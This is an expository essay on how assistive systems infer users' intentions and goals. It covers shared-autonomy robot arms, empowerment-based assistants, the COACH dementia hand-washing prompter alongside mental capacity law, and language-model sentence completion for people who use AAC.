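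Some people who liked hindsight optimisation changed their strategy and let the robot do most of the work. One of them never used the joystick along one axis, because the robot was already moving that way. The method assumes that people act as if the robot were not helping, so it cannot represent this change.

In the feeding study, full autonomy took away people's control of the arm and their choice of food. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", which is an objection to the outcome. Another said that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate", which a better guess about the marshmallow would not have fixed. The study could have separated the two complaints by telling the autonomous robot which piece each person wanted.

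People may also judge a robot's failures more harshly than their own. Five of the eight people who had a failure under full autonomy commented on the algorithm's failure. Only two of the 19 who had a failure under direct control commented on their own performance, and others blamed the joystick or their view of the food.

The equal completion times in Kim and colleagues' study rule out slowness as the reason people preferred more control, but not frustration or difficulty with the automatic mode. To isolate the wish for control, researchers would need to let people practise until both modes were equally easy, have both modes pursue the same stated goal, and then ask which they preferred.

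### Letting people see the robot's guess

If the robot shows which object it has inferred, the person can correct it early. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested this with 25 people (average age 28) on two tasks, shelving groceries and sorting recycling. The robot inferred goals the same way in every trial. In some trials it didn't reveal its guess, and in others it displayed or announced either its best guess or its confidence in several options.

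All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the assigned goal and reduced how often the guess changed. Adding confidence figures gave no further benefit on either measure. Trust increased significantly only in the sorting task, with a display that drew a single box around the most likely object. For shelving, 52% of people preferred to see all the options with confidence figures, but for the more cluttered sorting task, 48% preferred the single box and only 16% the full display.

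Because the inference method never changed, the improvement must have come from people using the joystick differently once they saw the guess. This is a problem for the woman who cannot push left. A box around the phone would show her that the robot had misunderstood, but she still could not push toward the cup. She would need a separate way to reject the guess, such as a button or a word. Belsare and colleagues leave tests with people who have motor impairments to future work.

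The arm's movement can also reveal the guess, without a screen. In Liu, Li and colleagues' *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot chooses the movement with the highest total of two scores:

λ × [log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most easily confused alternative)] + progress towards the inferred goal

The probabilities come from a model of how a person would move towards each goal. When λ is zero, the robot takes the most direct route. A larger λ makes the robot exaggerate its path so that the two goals are easier to tell apart.

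Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, they said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They named the inferred target correctly 54% of the time with direct movement, hardly better than guessing, and 96% of the time with a moderate λ. Another 15 people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The exaggerated movement reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised their average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. It also took 12% longer, so here, too, people gave higher ratings to the slower system.

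Some participants in the simulation found the strongest clarity setting too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that such a guess could be harder for the person to ignore. Their robot takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick. This lets her hand over a task once she sees that the robot has understood it, but if she let go because she could no longer hold the joystick, she would appear to be giving the same permission.

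### Goals that nobody listed

All of these robots choose from a fixed list of goals. If a woman wants to push the phone away and the list only includes picking up objects, the robot will always infer the wrong goal. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to keep proposing new goals, such as "open the oven" or "clean the plate", as the scene changed.

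The system uses the language model to generate many possible goals and groups those that mean the same thing. A goal's starting probability depends on how often the model generated it, and the system typically drops goals that came up only once. It then updates the probabilities by comparing the person's joystick input with the direction the robot would move for each goal. If the input points away from every proposed movement, the robot returns full control to the person. The system also caps each goal's probability at 95%, which leaves room to correct a mistake.

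Comparing only directions helps people with weak hands, because a gentle push counts as much as a firm one. It doesn't help someone who wants something on her left but can't push left. Her pushes ahead would still match a goal straight in front of her, so the robot would have no reason to hand back control. Another weakness is that the starting probabilities come from a language model's suggestions about what people commonly do in a kitchen, and a person with a disability may do things differently.

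Twelve people, with an average age of 22, compared this system with direct control and two other kinds of assistance. Success rates and completion times were similar to those under direct control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven preferred this system, and one preferred direct control. Participants complained that one of the alternative systems often resisted their inputs and that the other kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

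Fu and colleagues kept the robot's contribution small, with α at 0.1, so that people could always override it. But whether a person can override the robot also depends on her strength. If the robot's command is at full strength, a full push from her outweighs it nine to one. A push with a tenth of that strength counts for 0.09 against the robot's 0.1, so the robot's command would prevail if the two were opposed.

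### Increasing a person's influence instead

A robot can also help without inferring the person's goal, by increasing her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can influence what happens next. For example, it can move a box out of a corridor so that she can reach more places.

The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about what follows. If she presses two buttons equally often and each opens a different door, you can predict which door will open if you know which button she pressed, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both buttons open the same door, it is zero.

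Older definitions take the highest value she could achieve with any pattern of actions. Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead measured what they call effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), they trained assistants to increase the total of this quantity over time. They also proved a link with what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

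average reward ≥ (e ÷ beta) × √(effective empowerment)

where e is about 2.72. With beta fixed, quadrupling empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, that every situation is reachable under some combination of the person's and the assistant's behaviour, and that her wants are spread evenly over all possible situations. The guarantee is an average over everything she might want, so it doesn't ensure that she gets what she does want.

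The researchers tested the method only with simulated people. In a cramped kitchen in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, teams with the empowering assistant scored 91 points on average. Teams whose assistant made poor inferences about the person's rewards scored 39, lower than the 69 scored by teams whose assistant acted at random.

People do not always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. An assistant that optimized only for empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. For the same reason, it might stop a wheelchair user from locking her back door at night.

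Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Their assistant learned to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. To build the training examples, the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely each piece of existing code was, then kept the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a limit. The limit was one in 16 for the version they tested with people. For example, if the next words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their product would be 0.108 after four words and 0.022 after five, so the suggestion would end after the fourth.

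Eighteen people tried this assistant and the same language model without the training, limited to short suggestions. They preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so part of the benefit may have come from interrupting less.

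The assistant has no explicit model of the programmer's goal, but predicting what she will write next still involves a guess about what she wants. The guess is safest for routine code that almost everyone would write the same way. If her intentions are unusual, the assistant might finish a line differently from how she meant to end it, which matters even more in assisted speech.

### What the measure must know about ability

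Wheelchair drivers A and B, who both turn right 90% of the time, show whether empowerment avoids the problem of telling inability from preference. A prefers the right, while B tries to go left half the time but usually fails. If each turn leads to a different corridor, their effective empowerment at a single junction, in bits, is:

| | Stiff joystick | Joystick that always works |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.47 | 0.47 |
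| Driver B, measured from her attempts | 0.11 | 1 |
| Driver B, measured from her completed turns | 0.47 | 1 |

An assistant that can see B's attempts has a good reason to give her a better joystick, even without knowing where she wants to go, and no reason to change A's. But if it sees only completed turns, it can't tell the two drivers apart until somebody tries the new joystick. Myers and colleagues list the need to observe people's actions as one of the main limitations of their method.

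Suppose B has stopped trying to go left. Her effective empowerment is then zero with either joystick, unless the new one leads her to try again. An assistant that relied on her current behaviour would see no benefit in replacing the joystick, just as it would for someone who never wanted to go left.

The older measure counts actions that a person could take but doesn't, so it would increase if a better joystick gave B more options. However, it needs a correct model of what she can do. If the model wrongly assumed that all her left turns would succeed, the measure would already be at the full 1 bit, and a better joystick wouldn't raise it. A designer who measures empowerment from behaviour therefore risks mistaking inability for preference, while one who measures it from possible actions has to find out what the person can do.

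The distinction is easy to miss. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and write that the one with the key has more effective empowerment even if she chooses not to leave. That is true of the older measure, but if the calculation uses her actual behaviour, a key she never uses adds nothing to her empowerment.

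### Help at someone else's expense

A robot that clears boxes from a woman's path may leave them outside another resident's door, which gives her more freedom to move but leaves him with less. Yang and colleagues call his loss bystander disempowerment. They measure it as the bystander's total empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus his total with the assistant that serves the user.

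They tested it in simulated grids where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and the rules of the grid. Changing the assistant's objective also changed the rate when the layout stayed the same, so crowded spaces were not the only cause. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

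These percentages measure how often disempowerment occurred in small artificial grids, not how much it would matter in a home. The simulated bystanders also followed fixed rules. A real neighbour could complain or move the boxes back, though one who uses a wheelchair may not be able to move them. If he then stops leaving his room, an assistant that measured empowerment from behaviour would estimate that he had little left to lose.

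## Helping people with dementia: a hand-washing prompter and the law on their wishes

A woman with dementia wets her hands at a sink and then stops. She may think she has finished, she may have forgotten what comes next, or she may not want to go on. A helper has to interpret her pause without any command from her, whereas someone steering a robot arm at least pushes the joystick towards something.

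Memory loss can make a person forget her goal as well as how to reach it. If she turned on the tap to wash her hands and forgot why half a minute later, a reminder restores the goal she had. But if she has decided not to use soap, the same reminder pressures her.

### How COACH interprets a pause

Alex Mihailidis, Jesse Hoey, Craig Boutilier and colleagues built a hand-washing prompter called COACH, short for Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting Activities in the Home. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel, and a screen and speakers give the prompts. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) explains how the system decides what to do.

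COACH keeps probabilities for things the camera can't show directly. These include the stage of the task, which depends on whether the person's hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is running. They also include her awareness (whether she currently knows what she is doing) and her responsiveness (what kind of prompt she reacts to that day, if any). COACH updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as her hands move between the taps, soap, water and towel. If she does nothing new for a long time, it lowers the probability that she is aware.

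It can then wait, prompt her or call a carer. Prompts range from a short spoken instruction to a video demonstration. The designers set the system's rewards and penalties by hand. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Each prompt carries a penalty, which is larger if the prompt is detailed or the person is aware. Calling a carer also carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive.

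The real system plans many steps ahead, but a single step with invented scores shows how it chooses. Suppose that using the soap is worth 10 points. A prompt costs 3 points if the woman is aware and 1 if she has lost track, and calling a carer costs 8 or 6. If she is aware, she will use the soap 90% of the time, with or without a prompt. If she has lost track, she will use it 10% of the time on her own and 60% of the time after a prompt, unless she is unresponsive, in which case a prompt makes no difference. A carer always succeeds. The expected scores are:

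| What the system believes | Wait | Prompt | Call a carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to be aware | 7.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 20% likely to be aware, and responsive | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 20% likely to be aware, and unresponsive | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The system waits in the first case, prompts in the second and calls a carer in the third. None of the rows describes a woman who knows where she is in the task and doesn't want soap. Suppose the designers gave that explanation a 50% chance in the last row, and scored getting her to use soap against her will at −10 and leaving her alone at 0. Calling a carer would then score 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × (−10 − 8) = −7.2, while waiting would score 1.3. This change comes from allowing her to have a different goal, which better hand tracking would not do.

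In one session, a woman whom the researchers call S8 turned on the water, rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. COACH gave a short prompt after 31 seconds and a video prompt after 49, and she ignored both. The system classified her as unaware and unresponsive, and called the carer after about 70 seconds. The carer pointed to the soap, and S8 used it.

S8 may not simply have forgotten to use the soap. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) report in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* that when COACH told her to use it, she would often reply, "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH could not process speech, so her answer had no effect on its estimates.

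Her answer suggests she understood the prompt, but it doesn't show what she wanted. She may have objected to soap and given in to the carer out of politeness, or she may only have objected to taking instructions from a screen.

The model could also register a lasting refusal as more severe dementia. It treats a person's level of dementia as fixed for weeks and counts low awareness in one session as evidence of a higher level. Someone who paused at the soap every day because she disliked it would therefore tend to look more impaired. Hoey and colleagues stress that this estimate measures only how independently a person washes their hands and is not a clinical assessment.

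### The eight-week trial

Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH in a long-term care home in Toronto. They recruited eight people but withdrew two, one because of unrelated health problems and one because her aggressive behaviour raised safety concerns. The other six were aged 73 to 92. Based on their scores on a standard 30-point test of memory and thinking, five had moderate dementia and one, S1, had severe dementia. Substitute decision-makers consented for them.

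Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A carer helped as usual for two weeks, COACH took over for two, and then the researchers repeated both phases. During the COACH phases the carer left the room and returned only if the system called her or she thought the person's well-being required it.

| Participant (average test score) | Steps out of five done without a carer's help: usual care, then COACH | Carer interactions per session: usual care, then COACH |
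|---|---|---|
| S1 (4) | 0.38, 1.33 | 15.19, 15.56 |
| S3 (15) | 4.95, 5.00 | 0.11, 0 |
| S4 (12) | 4.10, 5.00 | 1.95, 0 |
| S5 (20) | 3.60, 4.53 | 4.10, 1.33 |
| S6 (13) | 5.00, 5.00 | 0.15, 0 |
| S8 (11) | 4.57, 5.00 | 2.05, 1.94 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, the average number of steps done without a carer rose by 11%, from 4.4 to 4.9. Carer interactions fell from about 1.7 to 0.7 per session. Mihailidis and colleagues give this fall as 60% in one place and 66% in another, but the individual figures support 60%. More than nine-tenths of the fall came from two participants, S4 and S5. S8 is recorded as doing all five steps unaided, which is hard to reconcile with her ignoring the soap prompts and responding only to the carer.

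Performance improved with COACH, fell when the researchers removed it and improved again when they brought it back, which is good evidence that something about the COACH phases helped. The prompts may not have been the main reason. COACH gave 299 prompts, but 152 came when the person had made no mistake, and only 30 of the 147 needed prompts led the person to complete the step. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that the system may have helped by waiting, since people sometimes carried on after a pause longer than most carers would have allowed. The carer was also out of the room, so nobody could step in too early.

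Many of the unnecessary prompts occurred because COACH misclassified a finished task as one that had not begun. It prompted people to use the soap 107 times when they had made no mistake, and 59 of those prompts came after they had completed every step. The designers had let the system's estimate drift back towards "dirty hands" to help it recover from errors, so people who were slow to dry their hands got another prompt. One participant, S6, would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to "shut up".

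Responding to prompts was not a reliable sign of success either. S5 did so more often than anyone else, but he also responded to the mistaken prompts, which sent him back to earlier steps and confused him.

The trial could show whether people washed their hands with less help, but not whether they wanted to wash them. The carer asked each person to wash, and the designers defined success as clean, dry hands. The researchers scored each step on a scale where zero meant "no attempt/refusal", so a person who could not start and a person who declined got the same score. Hoey and colleagues called the choice of rewards a major challenge and wanted to base future rewards on the views of carers and users.

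### Prompting systems since 2008

The next problem was detecting what people had done. Czarnuch, Cohen and colleagues (2013) ran COACH unsupervised in a washroom at a Toronto memory clinic. Over 41 hand-washing sessions by 20 people, it identified completed steps with 46.6% accuracy. Because it missed about half of what people had done, it had little basis for inferring why they had not done the rest.

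*Depth image hand tracking from an overhead perspective* (Czarnuch and Mihailidis, 2014) replaced the colour camera with one that measures distance, making it easier to tell a hand touching the soap from one passing over it. COACH then recognised 180 of 192 completed steps. However, the volunteers who washed their hands were connected with the research team, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system would work for people with dementia. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) proposed tailoring the prompts to a person's emotional sense of who they are, and demonstrated the idea in simulation. This might make the prompts less irritating, but the person would still be prompted to do the same task.

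Language models have made prompters more flexible without giving users much more opportunity to refuse. In Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues' *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a humanoid robot leads people to their medicine and talks them through taking it. Twelve healthy adults found a pill bottle in about 30 seconds when the robot guided them, compared with 92 seconds when it gave only spoken hints on request. In their instructions to the language model, the researchers treat reluctance as an unusual case, to be handled while keeping the user motivated to finish.

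Refusal is hard to build in, as a related project shows. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play a person with dementia, partly to produce data for future assistants. Fourteen dementia-care experts rated 112 of its responses and commented on 20. Five of those comments objected that the simulated person was too compliant. Making refusals more frequent, as the researchers propose, would be more realistic, but a simulated refusal doesn't come from anything a person wants. An assistant trained on such data could learn how often people refuse, but not how to tell when a refusal reflects what they want.

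Another team is fitting a robot's tasks to each household. The Concord Monitor describes one home that needed an alert because a man recovering from a hip fracture sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. The alert may prevent a fall, but no one can tell from it whether he has forgotten his injury or wants to get up despite it.

### The right to make an unwise decision

Carers and courts have faced the same uncertainty for much longer. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. Anyone who thinks otherwise must show, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to make a particular decision at the time. She is unable if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, so memory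 loss alone doesn't prove that she is unable to decide.

The Act also forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise. Suppose a carer thinks there is a 30% chance that a resident cannot make decisions about washing. Residents who can't decide refuse soap 60% of the time, and the others refuse it 20% of the time. One refusal raises the probability from 30% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. But the carer can't conclude that the resident lacks capacity merely because the refusal is unwise, or from assumptions about people with the same diagnosis. She needs evidence of how this resident decides, such as whether the resident can say what soap is for.

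The word "merely" allows an unwise decision to count as some evidence of incapacity. Under the Act's code of practice, repeated choices that put someone at serious risk, or a choice that is out of character, are reasons to investigate further.

If the resident lacks capacity for the decision, others must act in her "best interests". They must consider her past and present wishes, her feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the test is meant to consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes need not prevail.

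### From best interests to best interpretation

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill in making decisions, and legal capacity includes the right to make decisions that the law recognises. Mental capacity varies, but the committee holds that everyone keeps legal capacity and that states must support people in using it.

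According to the committee, a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, or poor decision-making skills cannot justify taking that right away. Under England's unwise-decision rule, bad consequences aren't enough either. But England also tests whether a person can understand and weigh information, which is a test of decision-making skills, and the committee considers that discriminatory. The committee also doubts that anyone can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

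When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" to replace a judgement about best interests. Suppose S8 had always disliked perfumed soap and the care home supplied no other kind. Her carers would have to consider her dislike under a best-interests test, but they could decide that preventing infection mattered more. Under the committee's standard, they could give weight to infection only as far as the evidence suggested that she cared about avoiding it.

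The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities later corrected an "and" to an "or" in its definition of substitute decision-making. A legal system now meets the definition if it removes someone's legal capacity even for one decision, allows others to appoint a decision-maker against her will, or bases decisions on what is objectively best for her. The committee wants states to abolish such systems. Governments' responses have varied widely, but the committee has not softened its position. In 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship, as recorded in a collection by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

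### Objections to the new standard

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, points out that the committee gave little guidance on what makes an interpretation the best one. Some readers take "best" to mean "true", so they look for the interpretation that most accurately describes what the person wants. Skowron argues that "best" and "true" must be kept apart. S8's case shows one practical difficulty with relying on accuracy alone. If "she refuses soap" and "she does not follow the prompt" fit the evidence equally well, her carers cannot use accuracy to choose between them.

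The committee's doubts about judging what goes on in another person's mind also apply to its own standard, since an interpreter has to infer what a person wants from much the same behaviour that a capacity assessor observes. In the committee's defence, a mistaken interpretation is still an attempt to do what the person wants, and her carers can revise it, whereas wrongly failing a capacity test costs her the right to decide.

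Critics also worry that following apparent wishes will expose people to harm or manipulation. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities answers that people with disabilities have the same right as others to take risks and make mistakes. It also requires safeguards against undue influence, whose warning signs include fear, threats and deception. These safeguards apply when a carer bullies someone into refusing treatment, but they help less when nobody is exerting pressure and a confused person is about to hurt herself.

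The hardest conflict is between what a person wants now and what she has wanted for most of her life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. He argued that doctors should follow it, because she signed it when she could still judge what made her life as a whole worthwhile. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo has an interest in the life she is enjoying now, and that people who sign such documents may not foresee what dementia will be like for them.

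Another philosopher, Agnieszka Jaworska, questioned whether people like Margo have lost the ability Dworkin thought so important. She argued that many people with dementia can still value things after they can no longer plan how to act on those values. If so, helpers should supply the planning and leave the values to the person. COACH divides the work in a similar way, except that its designers supplied the goal too.

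The committee's phrase "will and preferences" leaves open which should take priority when the two conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed treating "will" as a person's settled commitments and "preferences" as her current inclinations, and normally giving priority to the will. That would help a woman who has always cared about cleanliness but feels irritable today. But somebody must judge which of her wishes are settled, and that judgement could bring back the capacity test under another name.

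Advance planning avoids some of this guesswork. The committee says that the person herself should decide when her written instructions take effect, regardless of any assessment of her mental capacity. She could write, for instance, that her carers should insist on soap once she no longer recognises her daughter, though she may still object when they do.

### When refusal and inability look the same

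An interpreter can use much more evidence than COACH had. The English Act directs carers to written statements, past wishes and the views of people who know the person, and the committee asks states to recognise unconventional and non-verbal ways of communicating. For S8, this evidence would include what she said to the screen, her expression when she used the soap, and how she had washed her hands at home. Mood is also useful, though it can be ambiguous. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a review, mentions two studies in which people with dementia showed more signs of happiness after completing an activity with audio prompts, but someone can be pleased to have finished a task she did not want to start.

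Carers could also try giving S8 a familiar bar of soap. The care home's rules required liquid soap, and an 89-year-old may not recognise a pump bottle. If she used the bar without a prompt, that would suggest the pump had been the obstacle. If she pushed the bar away and said no again, it would be more likely that she was refusing.

When such evidence runs out, each approach has a different default:

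| Approach | What happens if nobody can tell refusal from inability |
|---|---|
| COACH | The system treats continued inaction as low awareness or responsiveness, prompts again and then calls a carer |
| Mental Capacity Act | The presumption of capacity stands, so a carer should accept the refusal; if she reasonably believes that the person lacks capacity, she acts in the person's best interests |
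| General Comment No. 1 | Helpers make further efforts to find out what the person wants and then act on the best interpretation, with no rule for a tie |

The English default protects refusals but risks leaving someone without help she wanted. For hand-washing that risk is often small, because the carer can accept a "no" and offer the soap again later. Delaying a heart tablet could be dangerous, so a carer has more reason to investigate a refusal quickly.

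Offering again can also mislead when the person forgets that she has already refused. If S8 agreed to use soap one time in five, a carer who asked five times a day would get at least one "yes" on about two days in three. If the carer stopped at the first "yes" and noted only that S8 had washed her hands, the record would make her look willing. The carer would need to write down the refusals as well.

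## Language models that complete sentences for people who cannot speak

S8 could refuse the soap aloud in a full, polite sentence, but someone who cannot speak may have to type her refusal, and may type only "no". The tools such people use are called augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), and range from picture boards to devices that read typed text aloud. Some AAC users type with their eyes or a single switch, so every letter takes time and effort. A language model can turn a few letters into a full sentence, but the user may not have meant the part the model added.

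### Short messages from slow typists

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some AAC users manage about 2. At that rate, "No thanks, maybe later" takes two minutes and "no" takes 30 seconds. A speaker who leaves out the last three words saves only about a second. *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) explains that AAC users often make up for the delay by using fewer words, so most of their conversational turns are one or two words long.

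Noisy rationality gives a rough idea of how little a short answer reveals. Suppose that sounding polite is worth 1 point to people who care about it and nothing to people who don't, that every 30 seconds of effort costs 1 point, and that beta is 1. Each person chooses between "no" and the four-word version:

| | Chance of a bare "no" from someone who cares about politeness | Chance from someone who doesn't |
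|---|---|---|
| Speaks at 150 words a minute | 28% | 51% |
| Types at 2 words a minute | 88% | 95% |

A speaker who doesn't care about being polite is 1.8 times as likely to say a bare "no" as one who does. For the slow typist the ratio is only 1.1, so her bare "no" is hardly evidence that she doesn't care. If she types all four words, that is better evidence of courtesy than the same words from a speaker. Listeners don't always allow for this, and Frisch and colleagues note that slow communication can give people a poor impression of AAC users.

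### How a few letters become a sentence

*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a system built for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. It lets users type only the first letter of each word. If a user types "ishpitb", a language model suggests five sentences, which might include "I saw him play in the bedroom". If the right sentence is missing, she can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", or select a near miss, such as the same sentence ending in "backyard", and ask for other words beginning with b.

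Cai and colleagues trained the model on about 1.8 million examples made from public collections of English dialogue. In simulations with sentences of up to ten words, the model found about two-thirds of the sentences from the words' initials and the earlier conversation. Without the conversation, it found about half as many.

The model's task resembles Bayesian inference:

P(sentence, given the letters and context) is proportional to P(letters | sentence) × P(sentence | context)

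Suppose a friend asks a woman whether she is coming to the day centre, and she types "i d w t g". The letters fit "I don't want to go" and "I do want to go" equally well, so they aren't evidence for either. If the model's prior makes the refusal nine times as likely as the acceptance, the model gives the refusal a 90% probability whatever she meant.

She can spell out more of the second word, but "do" might also be an unfinished "don't". Suppose that people who mean "don't" stop after "do" one time in ten:

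| What she types | "I don't want to go" | "I do want to go" |
|---|---|---|
| i d w t g | 90% | 10% |
| i do w t g | 47% | 53% |
| i don w t g | 100% | 0% |

A list of five suggestions would probably include both sentences, so she could still choose. If the device instead spoke the most likely sentence as soon as she typed the initials, it would decline the day centre on her behalf every time she wanted to go.

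A language model's initial assumptions about what a user wants to say come mostly from other people's writing. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, point out that what AAC users want to write can differ from the text usually used to train language models. Griffiths and colleagues add that most of that text comes from people without disabilities.

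More context can improve the guess. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) tested this on simulated abbreviations, such as "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which could mean "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". With context, one of five suggestions had the right meaning for 73% of the opening lines of 150 conversations about photographs, about double the share without it. The share reached 88% for computer-generated scenes, but the context for those included the speaker's emotion and reason for speaking, which the researchers already knew. A real device would have to infer both from the person whose meaning it was trying to work out.

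### What AAC users traded for speed

Two men with ALS, both experienced at typing with their eyes, tried SpeakFaster. After about four hours of practice, one typed scripted replies at 6.5 words a minute, compared with 4.1 on his usual keyboard. When he composed his own replies, he averaged 6.4 words a minute with SpeakFaster and 4.4 with his usual keyboard, but that difference was not statistically significant. The other man averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 phrases, compared with 8.1 in his everyday typing. Nineteen people who typed on a phone by hand gained no speed overall. They were 13% faster on scripted replies but 10% slower on replies they composed themselves.

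Reading the suggestions took up much of the time saved. The first man needed 3.5 to 5 seconds for each keypress, but about 13 seconds to choose a suggested sentence when he had a script and 21 seconds when he was composing his own reply. The researchers could check whether a sentence was right by comparing it with the script, but for his own replies they had only the sentence he chose.

In Valencia, Cave and colleagues' *The less I type, the better* (2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but it was important to them that the phrases matched their own style.

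Timing matters more for jokes. For *Why So Serious?* (2024), Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users, then had five of them try four joke-writing tools in staged conversations with a researcher. The simplest tool suggested a joke automatically. The others let users choose keywords, parts of the conversation or associations for the joke to use. Earlier studies had found AAC users reluctant to hand over decisions, much like some people steering robot arms. In this study, however, several participants rated the automatic tool well, and two liked it best because it was simple.

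One of those two, P3, never asked the automatic tool for a second suggestion or edited the first. When the researcher asked what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she used the tool's suggestion, which described the combination as "strangely delicious". She may only have wanted to get a joke in on time, but a listener could reasonably conclude that she likes pineapple on pizza. When asked whether the suggestions had matched her intentions, she said that they had and that they had "also influenced it".

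Participant P2 used the same tool very differently. P2 asked for new suggestions at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed original jokes. P2 complained that many of the keyword tool's jokes contained the chosen words but didn't fit the conversation. P5 used none of the automatic suggestions, but his eye-typing keyboard covered the part of the screen where they appeared, so he may not have been rejecting them.

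### Three months with a model of one man's speech

Tobias Weinberg, who led the joke study, uses AAC himself, typing on a phone and showing people the screen. In *I, Robot?* (2026), Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe what happened when he trained a language model on his own conversations. He recorded 19,764 messages over seven months, then used the model's suggestions every day for three months in 2025 and kept a diary.

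Weinberg chose his words differently once they were being recorded. Within two weeks he was avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes, partly because he did not want the model to learn them. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Before training, the researchers also removed 269 messages that a filter had marked as offensive. The model's prior therefore reflected a more polite Weinberg than the one his friends knew.

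He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. In 114 of those, he took every word the model offered. He averaged 42 words a minute when he used suggestions and 31 when he did not, though both figures varied widely. The model was good at explaining his research and at switching between English and Argentine Spanish. It was much less useful when he was helping a friend fix code, where he accepted two suggestions and rejected 738. He also rejected all 130 suggestions he was offered while in a hurry at an airport.

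Some suggestions were accurate but unwelcome, such as references to Weinberg's religion when he was introducing himself at work. Others changed what he said. While he was describing someone's study, the model offered "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", and he accepted it because it was true and helpful, although he had not planned to say it. A friend told him that since he had started using the app, they were always wondering whether he or the AI was talking.

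This is one person's account, and he designed the software. He also types quickly on a full keyboard and could dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type. For someone who types with her eyes, rejecting one takes much longer.

### Why accepting a suggestion is weak evidence

The first man in the SpeakFaster study would need more than two minutes to retype a ten-word sentence at the speed he usually types his own replies. He might therefore accept a suggestion that is nearly right just to stay in the conversation.

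Suppose half the suggestions a user considers say exactly what she means, and she always accepts those. The other half are near misses. If she can fix a near miss in two seconds, she might accept only one in ten unchanged. A suggestion she accepts unchanged is then exactly right 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 91% of the time. If fixing it takes two minutes, she might accept eight in ten unchanged, and the figure falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 56%. A system that recorded only her acceptances could not tell these situations apart.

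Tiredness makes this problem worse. Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept longer suggestions as they tire, and propose that the system could then offer more of them. This help may be welcome, but a system that treated acceptance as approval would conclude that a tired user had come to like the model's phrasing.

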